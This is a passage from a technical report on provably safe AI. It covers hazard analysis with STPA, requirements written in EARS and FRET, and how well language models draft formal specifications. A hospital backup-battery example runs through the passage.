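In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark set the goal of making a designer pandemic or a hacked nuclear launch physically impossible, however intelligent the attacker. People would write the specification, and a powerful AI would build a tool and prove that the tool met it. Tegmark's demonstration used a much smaller problem, adding binary numbers. A neural network learned the task, an automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and a proof showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition already has an exact definition, so the demonstration is evidence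 about extracting algorithms and proving them correct, but not about how to specify a pandemic.

Dickson's main example is DNA. The position paper proposed keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set limit for any sequence sent to a synthesiser. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for twenty minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Data on starting conditions are also scarce. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

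Ammann replies to objections of this kind that a sound model need not be complete. This answer works well for the battery, where one temperature limit can stand in for a vast number of chemical reactions, but poorly for new viruses. Biologists cannot rule out harm from many unfamiliar sequences, so a sound model would have to treat them as possibly dangerous, and the synthesiser would block much legitimate work. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

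Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have a narrower target that avoids this difficulty, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The property compares strings of letters:

G(the machine makes a sequence → the sequence matches nothing on the list)

The world model has to describe the machine but not the human body, so Dickson's figures about cells and brains no longer apply. One defender of the approach accused Dickson of attacking a more extravagant proposal than the real one. That criticism is only partly fair, because the position paper includes the broader target.

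The narrow guarantee still leaves several ways to cause the same harm. A pathogen missing from the list gets through. So does a listed one with a few letters of its genetic sequence changed, unless the property also forbids near matches, which would block some vaccine research. Someone could order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them. An attacker can also open the case and rewire the machine, which leaves Dickson's more basic objection that proofs apply to descriptions and not to the world. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. Engineers would have to show by experiment that the detection works.

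Dickson also argues that proofs about drones or synthesisers would be so valuable that, if they were remotely practical, examples would already exist. This argument is weaker now than in 2024. Proofs that common libraries never crash would have been valuable for decades, yet Anthropic and Theorem produced them only this October, after AI had made proving easier. However, the library study does not answer Dickson's doubts about physical models, because a processor's designers publish what each instruction should do, and nobody has such a document for a human cell.

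Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a good enough model must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need one itself. But people might be unable to read or check the AI's model. That model would also need to be accurate only for the plans the AI was considering, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

The two sides largely agree that harms that work through language are hard to specify. Dickson asks whose mind one would model to decide whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation, since the reader may post the answer anywhere and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar problems with proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because the effect of advice depends on countless facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. A rule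 against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. The complaint is justified for manipulation and for new pathogens, where nobody has a workable formal target. It is less convincing for attacks on critical software, unsafe commands to equipment and the synthesis of known pathogens. A very capable AI could do great damage in any of these ways, and engineers can restrict all three without modelling the AI's beliefs or goals.

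### An order of work

For harms that have a formal target, a team can compare the expected loss each set of properties prevents with the hours needed to write and review that set. The figures here are invented, and each property again takes 18 hours.

| Harm | Chance per year | Loss | Share prevented | Hours | Yearly loss prevented per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fire | 1 in 100 | £20 million | 90% | 36 | £5,000 |
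| Hospital without power | 1 in 100 | £50 million | 90% | 180 | £2,500 |
| Hospital misled about the reserve | 1 in 100 | £50 million | 50% | 18 | £13,900 |

The single property about the reserve figure comes first because it takes so little time to specify, although it prevents only half of the harm. The estimated chances of rare disasters may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so a team might reasonably move anything that could kill many people to the top, regardless of its ratio.

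To meet the end-of-2027 deadline, a fast programme would probably begin with crashes and memory errors in control software, since existing tests supply the properties. Conservative limits on temperature, power and stored energy could follow, along with a few outcomes for whole systems, such as the hospital's supply. The programme would leave new pathogens, manipulation and most harms that depend on people's beliefs for later, even though these include some of the dangers that led people to propose guaranteed-safe AI. Until someone finds a formal target for these harms, protection against them has to come from testing, human approval or keeping AI out of the task.

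Buyers also need to know which harms a proof covers. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". If the battery company advertises a verified controller after proving only that the software never crashes, the hospital may reasonably assume the proof covers its emergency power, and cancel the diesel generator.

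## Turning stakeholders' concerns into structured requirements

Once a team has chosen which harms to cover, it has to find out what stakeholders want, and they rarely say it in a form that an engineer can formalise. A hospital manager might say, "The hospital must always have backup," without giving an amount, a condition or a time limit. The manager is also unlikely to mention dangers that only an electrician would think of. The team can find requirements that nobody volunteers through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. It can then write each requirement in controlled English, a restricted form of English with fixed sentence patterns, to make it complete enough to formalise.

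### Finding requirements with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a hazard analysis method for finding harm that can occur even when every part of a system works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of lithium-ion batteries on an aircraft. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move. Leveson (2019) points out that the software had satisfied all its requirements and that the requirements were unsafe.

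STPA begins with losses, which are harms to anything stakeholders value. For the battery, these include a patient's death, a burned technician and lost income. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Having less than 8 MWh in reserve is a hazard because an outage could begin at any moment. The outage itself is not a hazard, because the company can't prevent it. Analysts then derive a constraint from each hazard, usually by reversing it. In this case, the battery must keep at least 8 MWh in reserve.

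The team then draws a diagram of what controls what. The AI controller sends commands to the power electronics, the temperature cut-off can override it, a switch separates the hospital from the grid, and the company's staff can take over by hand. Each command is a control action. Information also flows back, such as the reading on the charge meter.

For every control action, the team asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities. This table applies them to the command "supply the hospital", with requirements adapted from sentence patterns by Thomas (2020).

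| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The grid fails and the controller does nothing | The controller shall give the command when the grid fails |
| Given when it should not be | The hospital's diesel generator is already feeding the same wires | The controller shall not give the command while the generator is connected |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes a minute after the failure | The controller shall give the command within 5 seconds of the failure |
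| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The temperature cut-off ends the supply after an hour | The controller shall maintain the command for 4 hours or until the grid returns |

The hospital manager would probably never have asked for the generator rule, even though two unsynchronised supplies on the same wires can wreck equipment. In the last row, the temperature cut-off again conflicts with the hospital's supply. Engineers need better cooling, a second supply or a decision about which danger matters more, because rewording the requirement can't resolve the conflict.

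In the final step, the team looks for causes. A charge meter that reads too high could lead the controller to sell energy the hospital needs, and a jammed switch could stop a correct command from taking effect. From these scenarios, the team writes requirements for parts other than the AI, such as a limit on the meter's error and a monthly test of the switch.

The analysis grows quickly from one step to the next. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. If the battery has ten control actions, it could have 40 unsafe control actions and 160 scenarios, and the scenarios alone would take 40 hours at 15 minutes each. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything older methods found, and more, at much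 lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so others should repeat the comparison before planners rely on it.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies hazard analysis to products that use machine learning, reports that the analysis quickly became unmanageable when it covered more than the severe losses of traditional safety engineering. A team short of time could limit the losses it analyzes for the battery to death, injury and major damage, but it would then miss requirements about, for example, misleading messages to hospital staff.

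### Writing requirements in controlled English

The requirements in the table are clearer than the manager's sentence, but people can still interpret them differently. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) offers five sentence templates. According to *PAGE* (2025), the creators of EARS derived these templates from patterns in real specifications, and people without technical training can use them.

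| Template | Example for the battery |
|---|---|
| Ubiquitous (no condition) | The battery shall keep its hottest cell at or below 55 °C |
| Event-driven | When the grid fails, the battery shall supply the hospital |
| State-driven | While the grid is working, the battery shall keep 8 MWh in reserve |
| Optional feature | Where the site has a diesel generator, the battery shall start only after the generator disconnects |
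| Unwanted event | If the charge meter fails, then the battery shall stop selling energy |

To choose an EARS template, the writer has to decide whether a requirement applies all the time, after an event or during a state. But EARS does not require a number or a deadline. "When the grid fails, the battery shall supply the hospital" is a correct EARS sentence, and a battery that starts an hour after the failure and supplies one kilowatt arguably complies with it.

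*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) as an open-source tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that translates restricted English into temporal logic. Each sentence has fields for scope (the operating mode in which it applies), condition, component, probability, timing and response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

The translation gives ordinary words exact meanings that the people who wrote them may not expect. In FRET, "upon outage" refers to the moment an outage begins, and "whenever outage" to every moment while it lasts. Suppose an engineer writes that, upon outage, the battery shall immediately supply 2 MW. If the world model advances in one-minute steps, the battery can satisfy this requirement by supplying power for the first minute and then stopping. "Immediately" also means within the same time step,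 so the requirement does not specify how many seconds the real switch may take.

Leaving the timing field empty is worse, because FRET then requires the response eventually but sets no deadline. Users may catch such mistakes if they check the requirement with FRET's simulator and diagrams.

The best recent account of this work in a physical setting is *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot that helps people dress. The team began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct FRET requirements. They split sentences that contained several requirements. One such sentence required the robot to track the user, give an alert at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, which would have let a designer leave out the emergency stop. They also merged sentences that required the same behaviour in response to different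 hazards.

The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. The discussion averaged roughly four minutes per requirement, and at that rate 2,000 requirements would need about 137 hours of experts' time. Much of the discussion was about vague words. "In a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can show that a number is missing but can't choose it, so the team relied on the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A threshold of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. An expert can judge whether the robot can achieve that, but the person being dressed may have a different view of whether it is acceptable.

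Structured sentences can also lose information. One of the robot's requirements was to listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same FRET sentence, which required the robot to stop the audio once it detected speech but left out the requirement to listen. Teams should keep the original sentence beside the structured one so that reviewers can compare them.

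FRET's language also cannot express "for all" or "there exists". *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes this limitation in its report on applying the tool to an aircraft engine controller. For the battery, an engineer can avoid the problem by defining a variable for the hottest cell, as the temperature property already does. The industrial partner in the engine project liked FRET because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

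### What "always have backup" means

The hospital manager's sentence needs an amount, a condition and a time limit. The amount, 8 MWh, could mean energy stored or energy delivered. If 5% of the energy is lost between the cells and the hospital, the battery has to store about 8.4 MWh to deliver 8 MWh. In this example, all reserve figures mean energy the battery can deliver.

The condition is harder, because the battery can't hold a full reserve while it is supplying the hospital or refilling afterwards. If it refills steadily over six hours, it will hold only 4 MWh when a second outage starts three hours after the first, enough for two hours. To cover two full outages in quick succession, the company would have to reserve 16 MWh, or 40% of the battery's capacity instead of 20%.

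The time limit depends on how long the hospital's most important equipment can run on its own small batteries. The manager may have to ask the engineers who maintain it. Suppose they settle on 10 seconds, which includes the controller's 5 seconds and the time the switch needs. The single sentence then becomes three:

- While the grid is working, except during the 6 hours after an outage, the battery shall keep at least 8 MWh in reserve for the hospital.
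- When the grid supply to the hospital fails, the battery shall, within 10 seconds, begin to supply whatever power the hospital draws, up to 2 MW, and shall continue for 4 hours or until the grid returns.
- When an outage ends, the battery shall restore the 8 MWh reserve within 6 hours.

Engineers or an AI model can now draft a formal property from each sentence. The team still has to define "fails", because a half-second flicker should perhaps not count. It must also decide what happens if the grid returns for ten minutes and then fails again. The third sentence gives the company six hours to refill, but the hospital may assume it is entitled to another four hours of power when a new outage begins.

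### How well AI does hazard analysis

Language models can produce long lists of hazards in minutes. Researchers know more about the quality of the listed hazards than about which hazards are missing.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong. They also accepted 49 of 50 loss scenarios as useful, but 22 of those concerned hazards from unrelated systems that had been included in the prompt, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. This suggests that the annotators were lenient. The braking system comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which may have been in the model's training data. The experiment did not measure what share of an expert's hazards the model found, or how much time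 it saved.

Results are poorer when models work alone. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested them on hazard and operability studies, a method common in the chemical industry. Only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, and most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures for people to follow. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini produced a lot of material quickly but did not reason about the system as a whole. This is a serious weakness for STPA, which looks for harmful interactions between a system's parts.

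The largest test used newer models, including GPT-5.5. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car manufacturing projects, all about engines or motors that produce unintended drive force. Nine models received a description of the driving situation and had to describe the hazard, say who was at risk and rate the danger. Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that AI can recover what experts found, though identifying the people near a car is the easiest part of the task.

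No model scored above 0.20 for describing the chain of events that leads to harm, even though Wu and colleagues describe hazard generation as a strength. A typical failure was to omit the circumstances. In one case, engineers had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version had a straight road and no distance, although the distance determines whether the driver has time to brake. The equivalent for the battery would be "the hospital loses power", with no mention of the hot afternoon or the morning of heavy trading that had already warmed the cells.

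The models were also poor at rating danger. The car industry assigns each hazard a class based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avoid the harm. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few hand-written rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of dangerous cases that they labelled as needing no special safety measures from 15% to 41%. A battery team that let such a model decide which requirements to keep could lose important ones without noticing.

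### When to bring in the AI

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that a model's list can narrow what engineers look for. Engineers who read the list first tend to spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for what is missing, and they doubt their own ideas that are not on it. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort. The argument is theoretical, and the estimate draws on general automation research, not on an experiment with hazard analysts.

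Engineers and a model may find more hazards between them if the engineers write their own list before reading the model's. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers working alone find 70% of the hazards, a model finds 50%, and their misses are independent. Together, the separate lists miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the hazards and cover 85%. If reading the model's list first reduces the engineers' own contribution to 40%, the combined coverage is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, the same as engineers working without AI. Real misses probably overlap, because the model learned from documents that engineers wrote.

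Siddique therefore recommends that people finish an initial analysis before they see the model's suggestions. This improves the requirements but saves little time, because people still do their full share of the work. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60% to 80% in certification effort. A team could save a lot of time by letting the model go first and only checking its list, but Siddique expects engineers to overlook the most when they work this way.

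AI can save time more safely on the clerical work. A model can fill in the four questions for every control action, put interview notes into templates, list the fields that are still empty and keep track of why each requirement exists. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 75 possible links between hazards and losses, it found every link in the *STPA Handbook*. It also suggested others, some of which appear to be oversights in the handbook. Models can also flag vague sentences, because repeated attempts to formalise an ambiguous requirement tend to produce formulas that are not equivalent (Hall and Eiers, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*).

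The tool needs its own safeguards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards such as an unrecorded call to the model, a report sent out before anyone has resolved its errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. For example, if someone removed the diesel generator from the battery's description, the model would have no basis for suggesting the rule about two supplies on the same wires.

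### Choices that need people's consent

A model can't determine how large the hospital's reserve should be, because the choice trades one party's money against another's safety. Patients bear most of the risk but don't attend the meetings. Ammann lists this problem among the open challenges for Safeguarded AI, noting that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and that those choices should be legitimate to the people they affect.

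ARIA is funding six teams on sociotechnical questions. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine different people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on specifications developed through public deliberation. Other teams work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and verification that protects private data. That verification could help a battery company prove its reserve is safe without revealing its trading strategy.

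Ammann's thesis also calls for quantitative bargaining methods. Suppose the company and the hospital are negotiating over a reserve of between 8 and 16 MWh, and the hospital's benefit and the company's cost each rise by a constant amount per MWh. If the talks fail, the company will be as badly off as with a 16 MWh reserve, and the hospital as badly off as with 8. Nash bargaining, a standard method, gives the reserve r that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (16 − r)(r − 8), which is 12 MWh, or six hours of power.

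Now suppose the hospital has no diesel generator, so that failed talks would leave it as badly off as a 4 MWh reserve would. The product becomes (16 − r)(r − 4), and the answer falls to 10 MWh. The hospital now needs the battery more but receives a smaller reserve, because it has more to lose if talks fail. The mathematics is right in both cases, but patients could reasonably object to the second result, so people have to agree on a rule for sharing risk before a formula applies it.

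ARIA's call for these projects asked for technology that people can govern through representative deliberation. Deliberation takes time, and AI can only partly reduce it. A model could calculate how each possible reserve would have performed in the outages of the past ten years and explain the results to the hospital's board in plain language. But if the board meets every two months and sends the proposal back twice, getting from first discussion to approval takes four of the thirteen months left before the end of 2027. Fifty hospitals can deliberate at the same time, so the delay doesn't have to grow with the number of batteries.

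A national regulator could save most of that time by setting one reserve rule for every site. But each hospital would lose its say over the risk to its own patients, and a hospital with many people on ventilators would get the same four hours as one with none.

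## Drafting properties with AI

Suppose the hospital and the company have settled on one sentence: while the grid is working, except during the 6 hours after an outage, the battery shall keep at least 8 MWh in reserve for the hospital. An AI model can turn that into a formula in seconds. Let E be the stored energy in MWh. Three plausible drafts are:

- G(E ≥ 8)
- G(no outage → E ≥ 8)
- G(no outage in the past 6 hours → E ≥ 8)

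Each is a valid formula about the right quantity, but only the one with the six-hour window allows the battery time to recharge. An engineer who asks for a single draft and receives G(E ≥ 8) could easily approve it. The team is less likely to approve the wrong formula if it settles the logic and vocabulary, collects drafts from several models, and has a program merge the equivalent ones. It can then ask someone at the hospital about a sequence of events on which the remaining drafts disagree.

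### Choosing a logic

No logic can express every requirement. In September 2026 the inventor of the coding tool Claude Code mentioned that an AI model had used TLA+ to find timing faults in code, and many people online concluded that formal methods would make AI-written software reliable. Wayne (2026), who teaches and recommends TLA+, replied in *What TLA+ can and can't check* with a list of properties that TLA+ cannot natively express.

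TLA+ can express what is true in every state, what may change from one state to the next, and what eventually happens. Each statement must hold in every possible run of the system. TLA+ cannot express real durations, spans of two or more steps, statistics, the mere possibility of an outcome, or comparisons between runs, and the battery requires most of these.

| Requirement | Why TLA+ cannot state it directly | What can |
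|---|---|---|
| The battery supplies the hospital within 10 seconds | It measures real time | Signal temporal logic, which puts time limits on continuous quantities |
| The hospital keeps its power in 999 of 1,000 outages | It is a statistic over many runs | Probabilistic temporal logic, as in PRISM |
| Staff can take over by hand from any state | It says that some run exists | Branching-time logic, which separates "some future" from "every future" |
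| The controller never leaves the hospital worse off than doing nothing would | It compares two runs | Two copies of the world model, run side by side |

Engineers can work around some of the limits. The six-hour draft refers to the past, and Wayne handles such cases by adding an auxiliary variable that records history. For the battery, the engineer adds a counter c to the world model. It is 0 during an outage, then rises by one each minute until it reaches 360. The draft becomes G(c = 360 → E ≥ 8), which concerns one state at a time, so TLA+ can check it. The counter takes 361 values, so it can multiply the number of states the checker must visit by 361. Ten-minute ticks reduce that to 37, but the rule may then start ten minutes late. Someone also has to choose the counter's starting value, because if c starts at 360, a newly installed empty battery breaks the rule in its first minute.

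The controller's own code needs other logics. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) lists separation logic, which suits programs that share memory, and the higher-order logic of tools such as Lean.

A team must also decide how complete the formal text should be. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) orders the options by how much behaviour they cover. Tests cover single cases, assertions cover whatever happens while the program runs, and logical contracts, once proved, cover every input. Domain-specific languages go furthest, because a specification written in one is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Researchers have used such languages to produce verified parsers for 20 network protocol formats, all of which had published standards to start from.

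Partial specifications can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions on function outputs, written by language models, caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. Lahiri thinks it is most efficient to focus effort where different models would interpret the same request differently. Guaranteed-safe AI needs logical properties for the harms it covers, but the battery company could reasonably write full properties for cell temperature and the hospital's supply, and use only runtime checks for its trading income. Tests also help with the full properties. A single past outage, with the hospital's judgment of how the battery behaved, is enough to rule out a wrong draft.

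### Supplying the vocabulary

Before a model drafts anything, it needs a list of names with definitions. For the battery, the list might define E as deliverable energy in MWh, and an outage as no grid voltage at the hospital's connection for more than 2 seconds. Every name has to refer to something in the world model, or the verifier cannot evaluate the formula.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the names matter. It gave AI models descriptions of 100 systems and asked for a complete TLA+ description of each. A model checker then ran each answer with the settings file from the original. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 16% of the time, and 26% when the prompt also supplied the names used in the settings file. Across the three leading models, 64% of failures were well-formed text with the wrong names, and only 23% were syntax errors.

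Without shared names, a program can't compare drafts either. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that it did not test its formulas for equivalence because two formulas may use different names for the same thing, and there is no common model to show whether the names match.

Units need the same care, because a draft can be grammatical and still make the mistake of comparing the battery's power in MW with an energy reserve in MWh. *ReasonSTL* (2026) observes that most research on translating English into temporal logic uses true-or-false symbols and avoids real-valued signals, physical units and numerical thresholds.

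For a long text, an AI model can also write the vocabulary. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026) translated sections of Virginia's driving code into temporal logic. No list of terms existed, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole driving code and produced 352 terms. If a draft used a term outside this list, the system sent it back for repair. Generating the vocabulary this way is quick, but a bad definition damages every property that uses it, so an engineer should read the vocabulary before reading any formula.

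### Collecting drafts and merging the equivalent ones

Asking one model five times is a poor substitute for asking different models. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and had it translate each instruction into signal temporal logic five times. The translations were wrong in 77.8% of cases where the five drafts disagreed, and in 37.5% of cases where all five agreed. Given the model's overall error rate of 48%, these figures imply that all five drafts made the same mistake on roughly 28% of the instructions. If the errors had been independent, all five drafts would have been wrong on only about 2.5%.

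Saha and colleagues used two models from different companies, each at a low and a high randomness setting. A team could also give the models different inputs. If one model works from the controlled English and another from the manager's original words, a difference between their drafts may reveal something lost in the controlled English.

Asking one model to list every possible reading does not seem to help much. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on programming tasks. Of the 80 tasks with a sound reference specification, the model matched the reference on 65, up from 61.

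A program can then merge drafts that mean the same thing. It converts each temporal formula over finite sequences into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. The program then builds a third automaton from two of these, which accepts exactly the sequences on which the two formulas differ. If the third automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. For example, the program would group "Whenever the grid is working, E is at least 8" with "it never happens that the grid is working and E is below 8", so nobody has to read both. This method doesn't work for richer logics such as Lean's, where equivalence needs a proof and failing to find one doesn't establish that the drafts differ.

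The number of groups that remain depends heavily on the text. Saha and colleagues' four drafts were all equivalent 86.7% of the time for a set of robot instructions averaging 9 words, but 25% of the time for sections of the driving code, which average 273 words.

### A sequence of events that separates the drafts

The three battery drafts run from strict to loose. Any behaviour that satisfies G(E ≥ 8) satisfies the other two, and any that satisfies G(no outage → E ≥ 8) also satisfies the version with the six-hour window. To tell them apart, a program therefore has to look for behaviour that a looser draft permits and a stricter one forbids. An ordinary three-hour outage produces such behaviour if the battery starts with exactly 8 MWh and recharges at 1 MW once power is back.

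| Time | Event | E | G(E ≥ 8) | G(no outage → E ≥ 8) | G(no outage in the past 6 hours → E ≥ 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The grid fails and the hospital starts to draw 2 MW | 8 | holds so far | holds so far | holds so far |
| 15:00 | The outage continues | 6 | broken | holds so far | holds so far |
| 17:00 | Power returns and recharging starts | 2 | broken | broken | holds so far |
| 20:00 | Recharging continues | 5 | broken | broken | holds so far |
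| 23:00 | The reserve is full again | 8 | broken | broken | holds |

The hospital manager needs only the times, events and energy levels to judge whether the battery behaved acceptably. If the manager says yes, both stricter drafts are wrong. If the manager says no, the draft with the six-hour window is wrong, and a second question about the same story cut off at 16:00 decides between the other two, because by then the story violates G(E ≥ 8) but not G(no outage → E ≥ 8). Every answer eliminates at least one draft, so three drafts need at most two questions and ten drafts need at most nine.

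If the company chose G(E ≥ 8) by mistake, a controller could satisfy it by disconnecting the hospital as soon as the store fell to 8 MWh, which is when the hospital would need it. If another property forbade disconnection, the only way to guarantee both through a four-hour outage would be to hold 16 MWh beforehand, and the company would lose the use of a further fifth of its battery. G(no outage → E ≥ 8) has the same problem, because no battery can go from 2 MWh to 8 MWh at the instant power returns.

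The manager may also object for a reason that none of the drafts covers, such as that only 5 MWh would have been in store if a second outage had happened at 20:00. The sentence then has to go back to the people who negotiated it, so it helps to let the manager decline to choose.

Even after a clear yes, the team should ask about behaviour that the discarded drafts would have prevented. For example, at 17:00, with prices high after the outage, the company could sell the last 2 MWh and then recharge at 2 MW instead of 1, restoring the 8 MWh before 23:00. The surviving formula permits this, so the company's separate rule against discharging at or below 8 MWh on a working grid has to forbid it. The grid might also fail for a minute every five hours. Six hours would then never pass without an outage, so the surviving formula would never require any reserve.

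*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) tested how many questions such a method needs. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far, rather than relying on a handful of AI drafts, then asks about a sequence on which two of the formulas differ. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one stage the program's best guess allowed two pickups in a row. When the user rejected "pick up, pick up, deliver", the program replaced that guess with the right formula.

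The program identified all 36 target formulas from among up to 5.1 million candidates. After starting with ten labelled sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions, or 2.5 when the questions covered only sequences that could occur in the robot's surroundings. A world model can restrict the battery questions in the same way, so nobody has to judge a sequence in which the battery charges instantly. However, the user was simulated and always answered correctly. The program discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one careless mistake by a real manager could permanently eliminate the right formula. The method also can't find a formula that is missing from its list, which is a greater risk when the list contains only four drafts from AI models.

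The best evidence from studies with people comes from programming. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which shows a developer inputs on which AI-written programs give different outputs. The developer answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This large effect is evidence that people find concrete cases easier to judge than code, but it doesn't show how well they read formulas.

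### How well models write specifications

Two benchmarks from 2025 gave discouraging results. On Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, no model has a proved specification for more than 1.9% of tasks. *VERINA* (Ye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict for only 52.3%.

The CLEVER figures are out of date, and they partly reflected how the benchmark was scored. CLEVER has 161 short programming tasks, and a model passes only by proving its specification equivalent to a reference that the benchmark's creators wrote. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the creators accepted every finding. In the same audit, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of the tasks but proved equivalence to the reference for only 41.6%. The 98.8% is probably somewhat too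 high, because AI agents judged which readings were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the judgements.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, got a very different figure on the problem collection from which CLEVER derives. Their best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%. A specification passed only if each of its test cases, about 756 per problem, had a machine-checked proof. But when the same model tried to prove the test cases for specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, it succeeded on only 30.5% of them. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

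Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Verus-SpecGym*. They took 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked AI models to write specifications for them in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. They then converted each specification into a program and ran it on hidden tests, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, two other leading models on 51% to 58%, and open-weight models on at most 26%.

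Many of the faulty specifications were too weak. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the tests that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77%. When they added tests with wrong outputs and invalid inputs, which a specification should reject, the score fell to 58%. The model understood most of the tasks, since it could solve 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification in ordinary code.

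Temporal logic has had fewer and smaller tests. The table sets them beside the programming results.

| Source | Material | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 short functions | Proof of equivalence to a reference | 41.6% (98.8% defensible) |
| Yang and colleagues | 164 short functions | Proofs on test cases | 28% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | Hidden tests | 77.8% |
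| Bisharat and colleagues | 100 systems in TLA+ | Model checker | 16% (26% with names) |
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions in signal temporal logic | Equivalence to a reference | 52% for GPT-5.2 |
| Saha and colleagues | Short instructions, ambiguous ones removed | Equivalence to a reference | 96% to 100% |
| Saha and colleagues | Sections of driving law | People check one violation per formula | 83.9% |

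Ambiguity explains much of the spread. One of Saha and colleagues' instructions told a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there, without making clear whether the robot could visit the second place earlier. Their system scored 88% and 76% on the two sets with such instructions. After they removed the ambiguous ones, nearly a third of the total, it scored 96% and 100%. The collection behind the 52% figure has the same problem, as 114 of its instructions appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas.

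### How far the scores carry over to safety requirements

A contest problem has to be precise enough for an automatic judge to mark thousands of entries. Its specification usually relates one input to one output, and hidden tests help catch mistakes. But a hospital's requirement concerns events over hours, and there is no file of correct answers to check it against. Fedorin argues that better languages and tools can't settle whether a software specification fits its purpose, because that depends on the world outside the program.

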